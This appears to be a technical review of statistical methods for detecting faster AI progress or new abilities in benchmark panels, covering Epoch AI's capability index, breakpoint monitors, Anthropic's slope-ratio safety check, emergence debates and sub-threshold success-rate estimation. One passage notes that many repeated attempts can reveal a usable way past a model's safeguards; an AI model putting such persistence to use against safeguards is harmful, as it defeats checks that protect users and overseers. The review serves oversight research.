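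*Anchors* keep part of the measurement fixed. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which determines the zero and the unit of the ECI. Evaluators can't tell from these two fixed models whether the scale stretches above 150. Anchor benchmarks, which evaluators run unchanged on every model, provide a better check until they saturate or leak into training data. Evaluators then have to link the old anchors to new ones through models tested on both, and the errors accumulate. If each link adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 ECI point, the total error after four links has a standard deviation of 2 points.

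Because Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together and updates the data periodically, new results can change the scores of old models. Anyone who tests a detection method on past data should use the scores as they stood at the time. Otherwise the method uses information that nobody had then.

*Measurement invariance* means that models of equal capability have the same expected score on a benchmark, whichever group they belong to. An analyst can test this by fitting a benchmark's curve separately to older and newer models. Suppose each group has 20 models, and the logits of their scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of about 0.09. If newer models scored 57% on a benchmark instead of the expected 50%, the difference would be three standard errors.

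The test cannot distinguish a real new skill from contamination or practice on the task, because all three raise scores above what general capability predicts. If a change raises the logits on all benchmarks in proportion to their slopes, the general factor absorbs it and the test does not detect it. Educational researchers face the same problem when they link tests for children of different ages. Lewis reports that children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down through school, depending on the linking method.

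Rerunning old models gives the most direct evidence of how a change in test conditions affects scores. If five reference models gain an average of 6 points from a new scaffold, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average gain has a standard error of 1.3 points. The evaluator can subtract the average gain from new scores before comparing them with old ones. This fails when developers have withdrawn the old models, or when the new tools help only models that can use them. In the second case, the reference models show no gain, so the whole improvement appears to come from the new model.

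Finally, the analyst can repeat the test with raw scores, logits, a straight-line curve and ranks, and raise an alarm only if all four versions agree. This cannot raise the false alarm rate above that of the strictest version, but it reduces power. Ranks in particular discard the size of a gain, so a new leader slightly ahead looks the same as one far ahead. Requiring agreement also does not protect against errors that all four share, such as those from a contaminated benchmark or a better scaffold. For those, the evaluator needs new questions or reruns of old models.

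## What have monitors run on real benchmark data found?

Nearly all the monitors that organisations have run on real benchmark data track how fast a combined capability score rises. They fit straight lines to the scores of record-setting models and check whether the latest segment is steeper than the one before. None seems to use CUSUM or another sequential method with a controlled false alarm rate.

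### A doubling in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, where they knew when the pace of progress had changed. In a typical simulation, 600 models came out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Their capability followed a straight line, with noise of 0.05 units, and the line became steeper by a chosen factor at the start of 2027. Thirty benchmarks grew harder at the original pace throughout. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

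The method estimated each model's capability from these scores alone. It then fitted two straight lines, mainly to the frontier models, and estimated the date of the breakpoint where they met. It raised an alarm if the second slope divided by the first exceeded a threshold.

At the baseline noise level, detecting a doubled pace took two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

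The delay grows with noise as theory predicts. Under the cube-root formula for a change of slope, it is proportional to the noise to the power 2/3, so eight times the noise should make the delay four times as long. With 60 models a year, a pace of 0.55 units a year and one false alarm per 100 releases, the formula gives a delay of about two months. The formula assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly, so the simulated delay is about as short as the data allow.

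The formula also predicts that a fourfold acceleration takes half as long to detect as a doubling. But in the simulations it was detected only slightly sooner, and an eightfold acceleration was detected no sooner than a fourfold one. Ho and colleagues call this surprising. One possible reason is that models improving this quickly soon score above 95% on benchmarks that grow harder at the old pace, and the simulation discards those scores. The formula in their appendix also omits the noise after the breakpoint. If the simulations did the same, real delays would be longer than the simulated ones.

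False alarms are the method's main weakness. Their rate averages 38% and ranges from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. A short final segment explains much of this. Suppose the segment contains three frontier models, released at the start, middle and end of three months, that scatter around the trend by 0.1 units. Its slope then has a standard error of 0.57 units a year, more than the ordinary pace of 0.55. Noise alone would at least double the slope about one time in six, and searching for the best breakpoint creates many chances for this to happen.

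At this false-alarm rate, most alarms could be false. If the pace doubled in one out of every ten monitored periods and the method always detected it, only about 23% of alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag periods for a closer look. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration might be gradual, in which case a single breakpoint would describe it poorly.

### The acceleration of 2024

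On real data, the method placed a breakpoint in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so the method raised no alarm, even with more than a year of data after the breakpoint.

The threshold is more precise than the data can support. The average pace of 0.55 units a year has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and the slopes of the two shorter segments must be less certain, so a ratio of 1.95 cannot be distinguished from 2 or from 1.7.

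Later analyses with more data also found the acceleration, which makes it more convincing. Epoch AI extended the scores back to December 2021, although it warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other record-setting models. The table gives the original study's slopes converted at 24 ECI points per unit, the rate implied by the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

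| Analysis | Slower pace, in ECI points a year | Faster pace | Ratio | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8 | 16 | 1.95 | April 2024, estimated |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | 8 | 15 | 1.9 | April 2024, estimated |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 | September 2024, first reasoning models |

METR's time horizons also grew faster, but Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration there, of 40%, and dated it to October 2024.

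The April date is probably too early. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. On that date, the line for reasoning models in the September 2026 analysis is 4.7 points above the line for the others, so the change was partly a jump. Two lines that have to meet at a breakpoint cannot show a jump, so the fit starts the steeper line earlier. The two lines from the September 2026 analysis, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out.

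#### What a monitor would have shown at the time

Ho and colleagues did not rerun their method month by month, so nobody knows when it would first have raised an alarm. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough reconstruction, but they are recent estimates, not the ones an analyst would have had in 2024.

By June 2024, five models had held the record. The record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 2.4 points in the ten weeks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second pace is about nine times the first, so a monitor set to flag a doubling of the pace would have raised an alarm. However, the 90% interval for GPT-4 Turbo's score is almost six points wide, so the alarm would have been right only by luck.

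o1-mini, released in September, provided better evidence. A straight line through the five earlier records predicts a score of 129.2 for its release date, but it scored 136.6. Given how much the five records scatter around the line, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This would have been a credible alarm five months after the breakpoint the study later estimated.

Even this reconstruction overstates the monitor's performance. Some of the benchmarks behind o1-mini's score, such as the OTIS Mock AIME, were released after the model, and a baseline of five points is unreliable. People would also have learned little from the alarm, because OpenAI presented the models as a new type when it released them.

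### Three measures that accelerated and one that did not

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

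To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, predicted the later scores, added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average prediction error up to six months ahead, which is a stricter test than checking how well a curve fits data already used to fit it. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

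On the first three measures, a single straight line fit clearly worse than accelerating curves. Two separate lines fit best, with a jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the exact rate is unclear from the data.

The three results are not independent evidence, because the mathematics index uses FrontierMath, the OTIS Mock AIME and the hardest problems from MATH, all of which are also in the ECI. The winning curve also relies on hindsight, because it separates reasoning models from the rest, and an analyst in early 2024 could not have known that this distinction would matter.

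On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so the test found no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have concentrated on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

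Scores could also rise faster because developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues tested this by estimating capability separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported and ten that they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37. This makes heavy tuning a less likely explanation, although the test compared how high the scores were, not how fast they rose.

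### The Bayesian index and a record above the trend

In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the ECI to the Bayesian method described by Barry, which can compare models directly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The method suits a monitor in two ways. Before it uses any scores, it treats all capabilities within a very wide range as equally likely, and Epoch AI gives it no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so nothing hides a jump by pulling a new model's estimate towards the old trend. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, so an erratic benchmark counts for less.

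A change of method can itself create a break in a trend, but this one moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, which beat GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 and was above the trend before Astra. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point.

Epoch AI fitted the September trend to 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. For early November, the trend predicts a score of about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval. If nothing had changed, about one new record in twenty would score that high or higher by chance. The model's score may also depend on how the index treats perfect results.

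GPT-6 Astra was about three points above the same line in September. If the two gaps were independent, chance would produce a combined excess that large about 3% of the time. The gaps are not independent, because an error in the fitted line affects both, so the true probability is higher and the evidence is weaker.

The choice of starting point can make the recent rise look much steeper. The record rose at a rate of 27 points a year from Claude Fable 5 in June, at 162.5, to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, nearly double the trend. But no model had beaten the June record by mid-August, and the frontier had fallen two points below the trend line, so part of the later rise only made up that shortfall.

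### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic uses a similar index to help decide whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets the threshold at roughly two years of progress in one year, provided that the automation of research causes the acceleration. Anthropic introduced a measurement of the pace of AI progress in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026.

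Anthropic's version of the ECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few benchmarks and models link the internal scores to the public ones, so the values are not comparable with the public index. Anthropic keeps only its own models that set a new company record, splits their history at a breakpoint, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest.

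For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, a wide range mainly because the same jump looks steeper over a shorter period. Anthropic later reported that the line through its eight earlier records rises by 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If the whole gap opened in the two months since the previous record, set by Claude Opus 4.6, progress in those months was about 3.6 times as fast as before. If the gap opened over six months, the ratio is 1.9.

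The highest ratios therefore depend on very little data. With a two-month final segment, a two-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the ratio by about 0.9. Anthropic says that its error bars are large because few benchmarks are hard enough for this model, and that another reasonable set of benchmarks could give a different result.

Anthropic also recomputed the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. The other monitors lack this check. It is the right way to measure how often the method raises false alarms, but the system card doesn't give a rate.

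#### Ruling out an acceleration

Anthropic regards the ratio mainly as a way to rule out acceleration caused by AI, since AI cannot be making capability rise faster if capability is not rising faster. This reasoning works only if the measurement would have detected an acceleration, and it often would not detect one within a few months.

The public index can be used to estimate how quickly a monitor would detect faster progress. Suppose the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year. After three months, the frontier would be 3.5 points above the old trend. Epoch AI's prediction interval for June 2026 implies that new records scatter around their predicted values by about 2.4 points. With that scatter, a test of one new record at a 5% false alarm rate would detect the doubling 42% of the time after three months and 89% of the time after six. A test that finds no acceleration is therefore reassuring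 about the pace six months ago, but it could easily miss a change in the last month.

#### Why Anthropic set the alarm aside

Although most of the range was above 2, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the staff involved, who attributed the gains to human research done without much help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this because the company considers the details sensitive. It did give external reviewers more information.

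Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that this less than doubles the pace of progress, since experiments also need computing power, and that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. When the company looked into early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself, it found the contributions were smaller than reported. The most important factor was the experience of working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing senior researchers.

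The company also argues that the slope up to a model reflects the research that produced it, so the slope can only show whether earlier models sped up research. Any speedup from Mythos Preview would appear in its successors' scores. This is a problem for early detection, because if a feedback loop began, the slope would show it at least one generation of models late.

The slope alarm prompted an investigation, as it was meant to, but it contains no information about causes, and the decision rested on evidence from outside the panel. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

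Later models did not resolve the question. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was only about one point above the old line. The slope ratio excludes it because it scored below Mythos Preview. A method that counts only record scores therefore ignores results that might weaken an alarm. But a less capable model is weak evidence of how far the frontier has moved.

Anthropic still reports the measurement, most recently for Claude Haiku 5.5. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether research at Anthropic was accelerating. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled, and its figure for the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

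No public monitor covers unreleased models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Epoch AI's published scores do not include it. Claude Fable 5, which set the public record two months later, was within a point of the public trend. The bend that Anthropic saw in its internal data in April did not appear in the public panel.

### Searching for a new axis

All these monitors reduce a model to one number. A version of the index with four skill axes appeared in September 2026. In principle, it could show a new kind of ability as a new direction in the scores. Its axes represent fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It also includes human groups as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts.

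Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one. Some of this gain probably comes from the human groups, who do very well on abstract puzzles but often score close to chance on graduate-level science. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and a single axis cannot describe both. The result is therefore weaker evidence that AI models differ from one another along four separate axes.

The axes also depended on assumptions that the researchers added. Only 6% of the cells in the table had scores, about six per test-taker, and many arrangements of abilities and benchmarks fitted those scores equally well. Without added assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. When the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, the runs still split between two solutions. The runs produced the same axes only after the researchers also assumed that each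 new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. With three axes instead of four, the runs split even under both assumptions.

Four of the ten final runs still reached a second solution, which had the same axes but different positions on the agentic axis for the human groups and 18 older or smaller models. This shifted the forecast dates for AI overtaking some human groups by months to years. The positions of the frontier models hardly changed.

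For an evaluator who wants to find a new factor, these results are discouraging in three ways.

- **Sparse scores hide new factors.** By the rule that a spike's effective strength shrinks in proportion to the share of scores present, a new factor in a panel that is 6% full would have to be about 17 times as strong as in a complete one.
- **Axes can move without any new ability.** An analyst who refits the index after every release could land on a different solution by chance. If each refit had a 60% chance of reaching one solution and a 40% chance of reaching the other, two successive refits would disagree 48% of the time. Before treating a new axis as a discovery, the analyst would have to show that it differs more from the old axes than repeated runs on the same data differ from one another.
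- **The assumptions fill in what the scores do not show.** The expectation of steady improvement supplies part of the estimate for a new model with few scores, and this is the model that matters most for early detection. The axis for older question-answering tests is an extreme case. The benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024, so the positions of today's frontier models on it come almost entirely from the assumptions.

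The second problem would be smaller if the analyst estimated the axes from earlier models, held them fixed, and ran the residual and eigenvalue tests on the variation those axes don't explain.

### Faster progress or a new kind of ability

The published monitors have therefore been shown to do only one of the two tasks, detecting faster general progress, and they do it with a delay of months and many false alarms. The acceleration of 2024 is a real example of faster progress, though analysts established it in hindsight.

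A slope monitor is poorly suited to detecting a new skill that affects only a few benchmarks. If a new skill raised a model's results on four of 40 equally weighted benchmarks by as much as a 10-point ECI gain would, the combined score would rise by only about one point, well within its usual error. The simulations by Ho and colleagues do not cover this case. They varied the share of models that accelerated, but each of those models improved in general capability, and therefore on every benchmark.

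The closest thing to a demonstration on real data comes from cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack. An index for one field can therefore show a jump that an average over all fields would dilute. But Epoch AI built this index to check a claim that Anthropic had already made, so it confirmed a known advance rather than discovering a new one.

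The other candidates are even weaker. The analysis found "Claudiness", a lasting difference between developers, by looking back over a fixed set of scores. Krakauer reported a drop in the first component when reasoning models arrived, but that result depends on four models.

No published study seems to have used a benchmark panel to detect a new kind of capability before it was known from other evidence. The arrival of reasoning models would be a good test case. An analyst could take the panel as it stood in each month of 2024, subtract the general factor, and record when the residuals first showed the new capability and how many false alarms came before that.

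## Would finer measurement give earlier warning than more benchmarks?

Evaluators who want earlier warning can add benchmarks, use more questions or attempts per benchmark, or replace pass-or-fail scoring with a graded measure. Adding benchmarks helps most when the existing ones miss the new ability, but more precise scoring often helps more if the ability already affects some of their scores.

The table uses the earlier example of a capability that raises four of 40 benchmarks by 1.5 noise standard deviations. The figures come from the pooling formulas, with independent noise and a 5% false alarm rate.

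| Panel | Power of the largest-score test | Power of the sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 benchmarks, 4 respond | 27% | 24% |
| 80 benchmarks, 4 respond | 20% | 16% |
| 80 benchmarks, 8 respond | 32% | 38% |
| 40 benchmarks, 4 respond, noise variance halved | 58% | 38% |

Halving the noise variance helps at least as much as doubling both the panel and the number of benchmarks that respond. Doubling the panel lowers detection power if none of the added benchmarks respond.

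But more precise measurement can't remove the ordinary differences between models, which also count as noise. If these differences make up half of the noise variance, even perfect measurement would only achieve the result in the last row.

### More questions or more attempts

If a model attempts each of n questions K times, Miller splits the variance of its average score into two parts:

(V + W/K)/n.

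V measures how much the chance of success varies between questions, and W is the average run-to-run variance of a single attempt. More attempts per question reduce only the run-to-run part of the score's variance. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two attempts per question then cut the score's variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. With 400 answers in total, 100 questions attempted four times give a standard error of 3.5 points, while 400 questions attempted once give 2.5. Adding questions is therefore better if a new question costs the same as an extra attempt, but extra attempts need only computing power.

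Repeated attempts at each question help more in a panel than this example suggests, because every model answers the same questions and the question noise they share cancels out when models are compared. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models question by question and found that the remaining question noise is usually smaller than the run-to-run noise.

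One of Wang's examples is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing their answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Near the floor, the benefit of repeated attempts depends on why the score is low. In the earlier example, success rates of 2% and 4% on 100 questions differed by only 0.8 standard errors. If each model has the same chance of solving every question, 100 attempts per question raise the difference to about 8 standard errors. If the first model instead always solves the same two questions and never any others, repeating the questions adds no information about it.

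Lowering a model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers less random, does not replace running more attempts at each question. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, it removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance stays the same and averaging repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

### Partial credit on a 20-step task

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it completes each step with 80% accuracy, independently of the others, it finishes the task about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 90% accuracy per step, it finishes about 12% of the time. Most of the improvement in the underlying skill can therefore happen while the pass rate is close to zero.

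The next table shows how well three scoring methods detect a smaller improvement, from 80% to 85% per step, on 100 such tasks. These figures are also calculated for the example.

| What the evaluator records | At 80% per step | At 85% per step | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model finished the task | 1.2% | 3.9% | 1.2 |
| Number of steps before the first error | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
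| Accuracy on every step, scored separately | 80% | 85% | 4.2 |

A pass-or-fail test would need about 11 times as many tasks to match the last row. But scoring every step requires a way to continue after an error, for example by giving the model the correct result of the previous step. Real errors also tend to cluster, which reduces the advantage.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have disputed whether graded measures can give early warning in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at about 10²³.

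A flat score is easy to misread. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance using about eight times as much compute, without the architectural changes they had proposed.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring creates such jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, it gets all L tokens right with probability about p^L, as in the 20-step task. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models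 scored above chance on the original pass-or-fail measure.

Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, supports the same conclusion. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probability it gave each option, the jumps in its scores disappeared.

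Critics accepted much of this but disputed the conclusion. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei replied that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the paper does not explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when. Barak (2023) added in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. Without that knowledge, an evaluator cannot design partial credit in advance.

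Other researchers found jumps that remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, falls below a threshold, even on continuous measures. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers.

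A rising graded score is therefore useful evidence that an ability is developing, but it may give little indication of when accuracy will rise. A flat score doesn't rule out a later jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, models assigned more probability to the correct answers while their accuracy was still near chance, but this did not indicate when accuracy would rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers cannot yet determine whether new methods will make such abilities more predictable.

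### Looking below the floor

An evaluator can measure a very low success rate by letting a model try until it succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues call this method PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). If a model needs K attempts to produce r correct answers, they estimate its success rate as r/K. They usually stopped after one or two successes and allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question, enough to detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

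They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. On many tasks, the success rate followed

exp(−cN^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted to the task. They fitted this curve to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest. The best-known result is for HumanEval, where they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%, an error of 0.05% of its value.

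That was the most accurate of four predictions. The other three were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used to fit the curve. On five of eight further tasks, success rates accelerated faster than the curve allows. On the remaining three tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because random guesses hide small improvements.

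Low success rates matter when someone can make many attempts and recognise a correct answer. A model with a 0.1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates success rates over many attempts from a limited number of samples (10,000 in its main comparison). For tasks such as finding a way past a model's safeguards, a benchmark with one attempt per question can miss an ability that is already usable.

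#### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Extra training on a task can bring out an ability in models that otherwise score at chance, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this effect into a forecast. They found that with more training examples, accuracy rises above chance in still weaker models. They describe the training loss at which the rise begins as

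E = k(log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. By extrapolating down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, they predict when models will acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored around chance, and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks. They then removed the most advanced versions from the fit to see how early a prediction could succeed.

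| Benchmark | Extra training compute between the forecast and the first models with the ability |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times |

If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, a fourfold lead in compute would give a year's warning and a twofold lead would give six months. That would be much more warning than most panel tests give, but the evidence is limited. All four abilities were already known, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded. For a harder programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, but no Llama 2 model of that size existed to test the prediction.

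Fine-tuning also requires training data for the task, so the evaluator must already know which ability to look for. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills.

### Choosing measures with a strong signal

In *Signal and Noise* (2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues tested which benchmarks support reliable conclusions from small models. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, with both divided by the average score.

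In a comparison of models trained on 25 different datasets, the ranking of small models matched that of models with a billion parameters more often on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio. The correlation across benchmarks was 0.79, while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly with this agreement.

Using more questions did not always help. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and ranked the models correctly 2.6 percentage points more often. Faulty questions may explain part of this difference, since ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

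Heineman and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to the reference answer, expressed in bits per byte of text. The table shows the effect when they used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with a billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, graded | Correct rankings, usual score | Correct rankings, graded |
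|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, the usual score ranked pairs of models about as well as chance, because the small models solved almost no problems. The graded measure still separated the models. But when the researchers used it to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's score on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

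These results are encouraging for early detection, but the study ranked ordinary models and did not look for new abilities. Selecting benchmarks by their current signal-to-noise ratio could delay detection. A benchmark that no model can yet solve has almost no signal, so this rule would remove it just before it became useful. The graded measure also requires a model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. It gives little credit for a correct solution that differs from the reference answer.

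### Signs inside a model

The 2026 evidence for still earlier signs comes from small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting values, and recorded when each learned to continue repeated sequences. A component that attends to the previous token formed a median of 975 training steps before the models learned this ability, a lead of about 15% of the training run. The component's timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned the ability.

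Training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The graded improvement in behaviour before the jump was almost uncorrelated with the jump's timing (−0.03), so scoring the outputs more finely would not have helped to forecast the jump in this case.

The internal sign can also produce false alarms. In a second artificial language, the component was useful for another reason, and it formed in all ten models that the researcher had prevented from learning the ability. An alarm that also required a slight improvement in behaviour had no false alarms in these models. The component also appeared before the ability in public models from three families, but these have too few comparable training runs to test a forecast. No published study seems to have tested such a forecast on a current frontier model, and outsiders would need access to the model's internal states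 to do so.

### Abilities that no benchmark touches

If a new ability changes none of the scores in a panel, no statistical test on that panel can detect it more often than it gives false alarms. More attempts and finer scoring do not help because there is no shift to measure, so detecting the ability requires a new benchmark.

The variety of benchmarks then matters more than their number. Suppose a new ability has a 5% chance of affecting any one kind of task, independently of the others. A panel of 40 benchmarks, each testing a different kind of task, would miss the ability 13% of the time. If the 40 benchmarks covered only eight kinds of task, the panel would miss it 66% of the time.

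Jason Wang's *The Evaluation Blind Spot* attempts a general theory of this problem. It treats each benchmark as a measurement of an unknown shape from one direction, much as an X-ray shows a body from one side. Two models with the same scores could still have different shapes. In the theory, the largest difference that m benchmarks can leave hidden shrinks roughly in proportion to

m^(−1/(d − 1)),

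where d is the panel's effective dimensionality. Wang estimates d at between 2.9 and 4.8 for the stronger half of the models on three leaderboards. With d = 5, halving the hidden difference would take 16 times as many benchmarks.

This formula covers only the directions that the panel already measures to some extent. For an ability outside those directions, the theory shows only that two models differ by at most 2R, where R is the distance from the average model to the most unusual one. This limit is trivial because 2R is the full width of the space, so the theory does not estimate how much a panel misses entirely.

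The theory also assumes that a model's capabilities form a convex shape, one without dents, and that scores respond to them almost linearly. Wang checked linearity by predicting each benchmark's scores from the panel's five largest components. The components explained a median of 98% of the variance for all the models but 88% for the stronger half, so the linearity assumption is weakest where new abilities are most likely to appear. The check also can't reveal an ability that none of the benchmarks measures, because the components come from those same benchmarks.

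The published estimates of the blind spot cannot be correct, because they exceed the theory's maximum of 2R. The estimates for the three leaderboards are 21.2, 27.6 and 16.1 standardised units, while the maximums are 10.1, 14.6 and 8.6. The error comes from the angles in the calculation, which the paper gives as 1.88 to 2.10 radians even though its definition limits them to a right angle, or 1.57 radians. The paper's claim that the blind spot is 52 to 127 times as large as the statistical noise is therefore unsupported.

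In a simpler experiment that does not depend on the geometry, Wang split 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two groups had different top models. The top rank therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, although with 148 models and a near tie between the top two, small differences and noise could also change the winner.

Wang also proposes a way to choose the benchmarks that add the most new information, and finds that seven of the 12 cover 90% of what the full set measures. This method can help an evaluator save money on redundant tests, but it cannot detect anything that none of the 12 measures.

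### How gaps in testing delay an alarm

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how such gaps affect the time it takes to notice a dangerous ability. They place all dangers on one scale of severity, y. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the available tests are at each level, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If a system's true level is y_t, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

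exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

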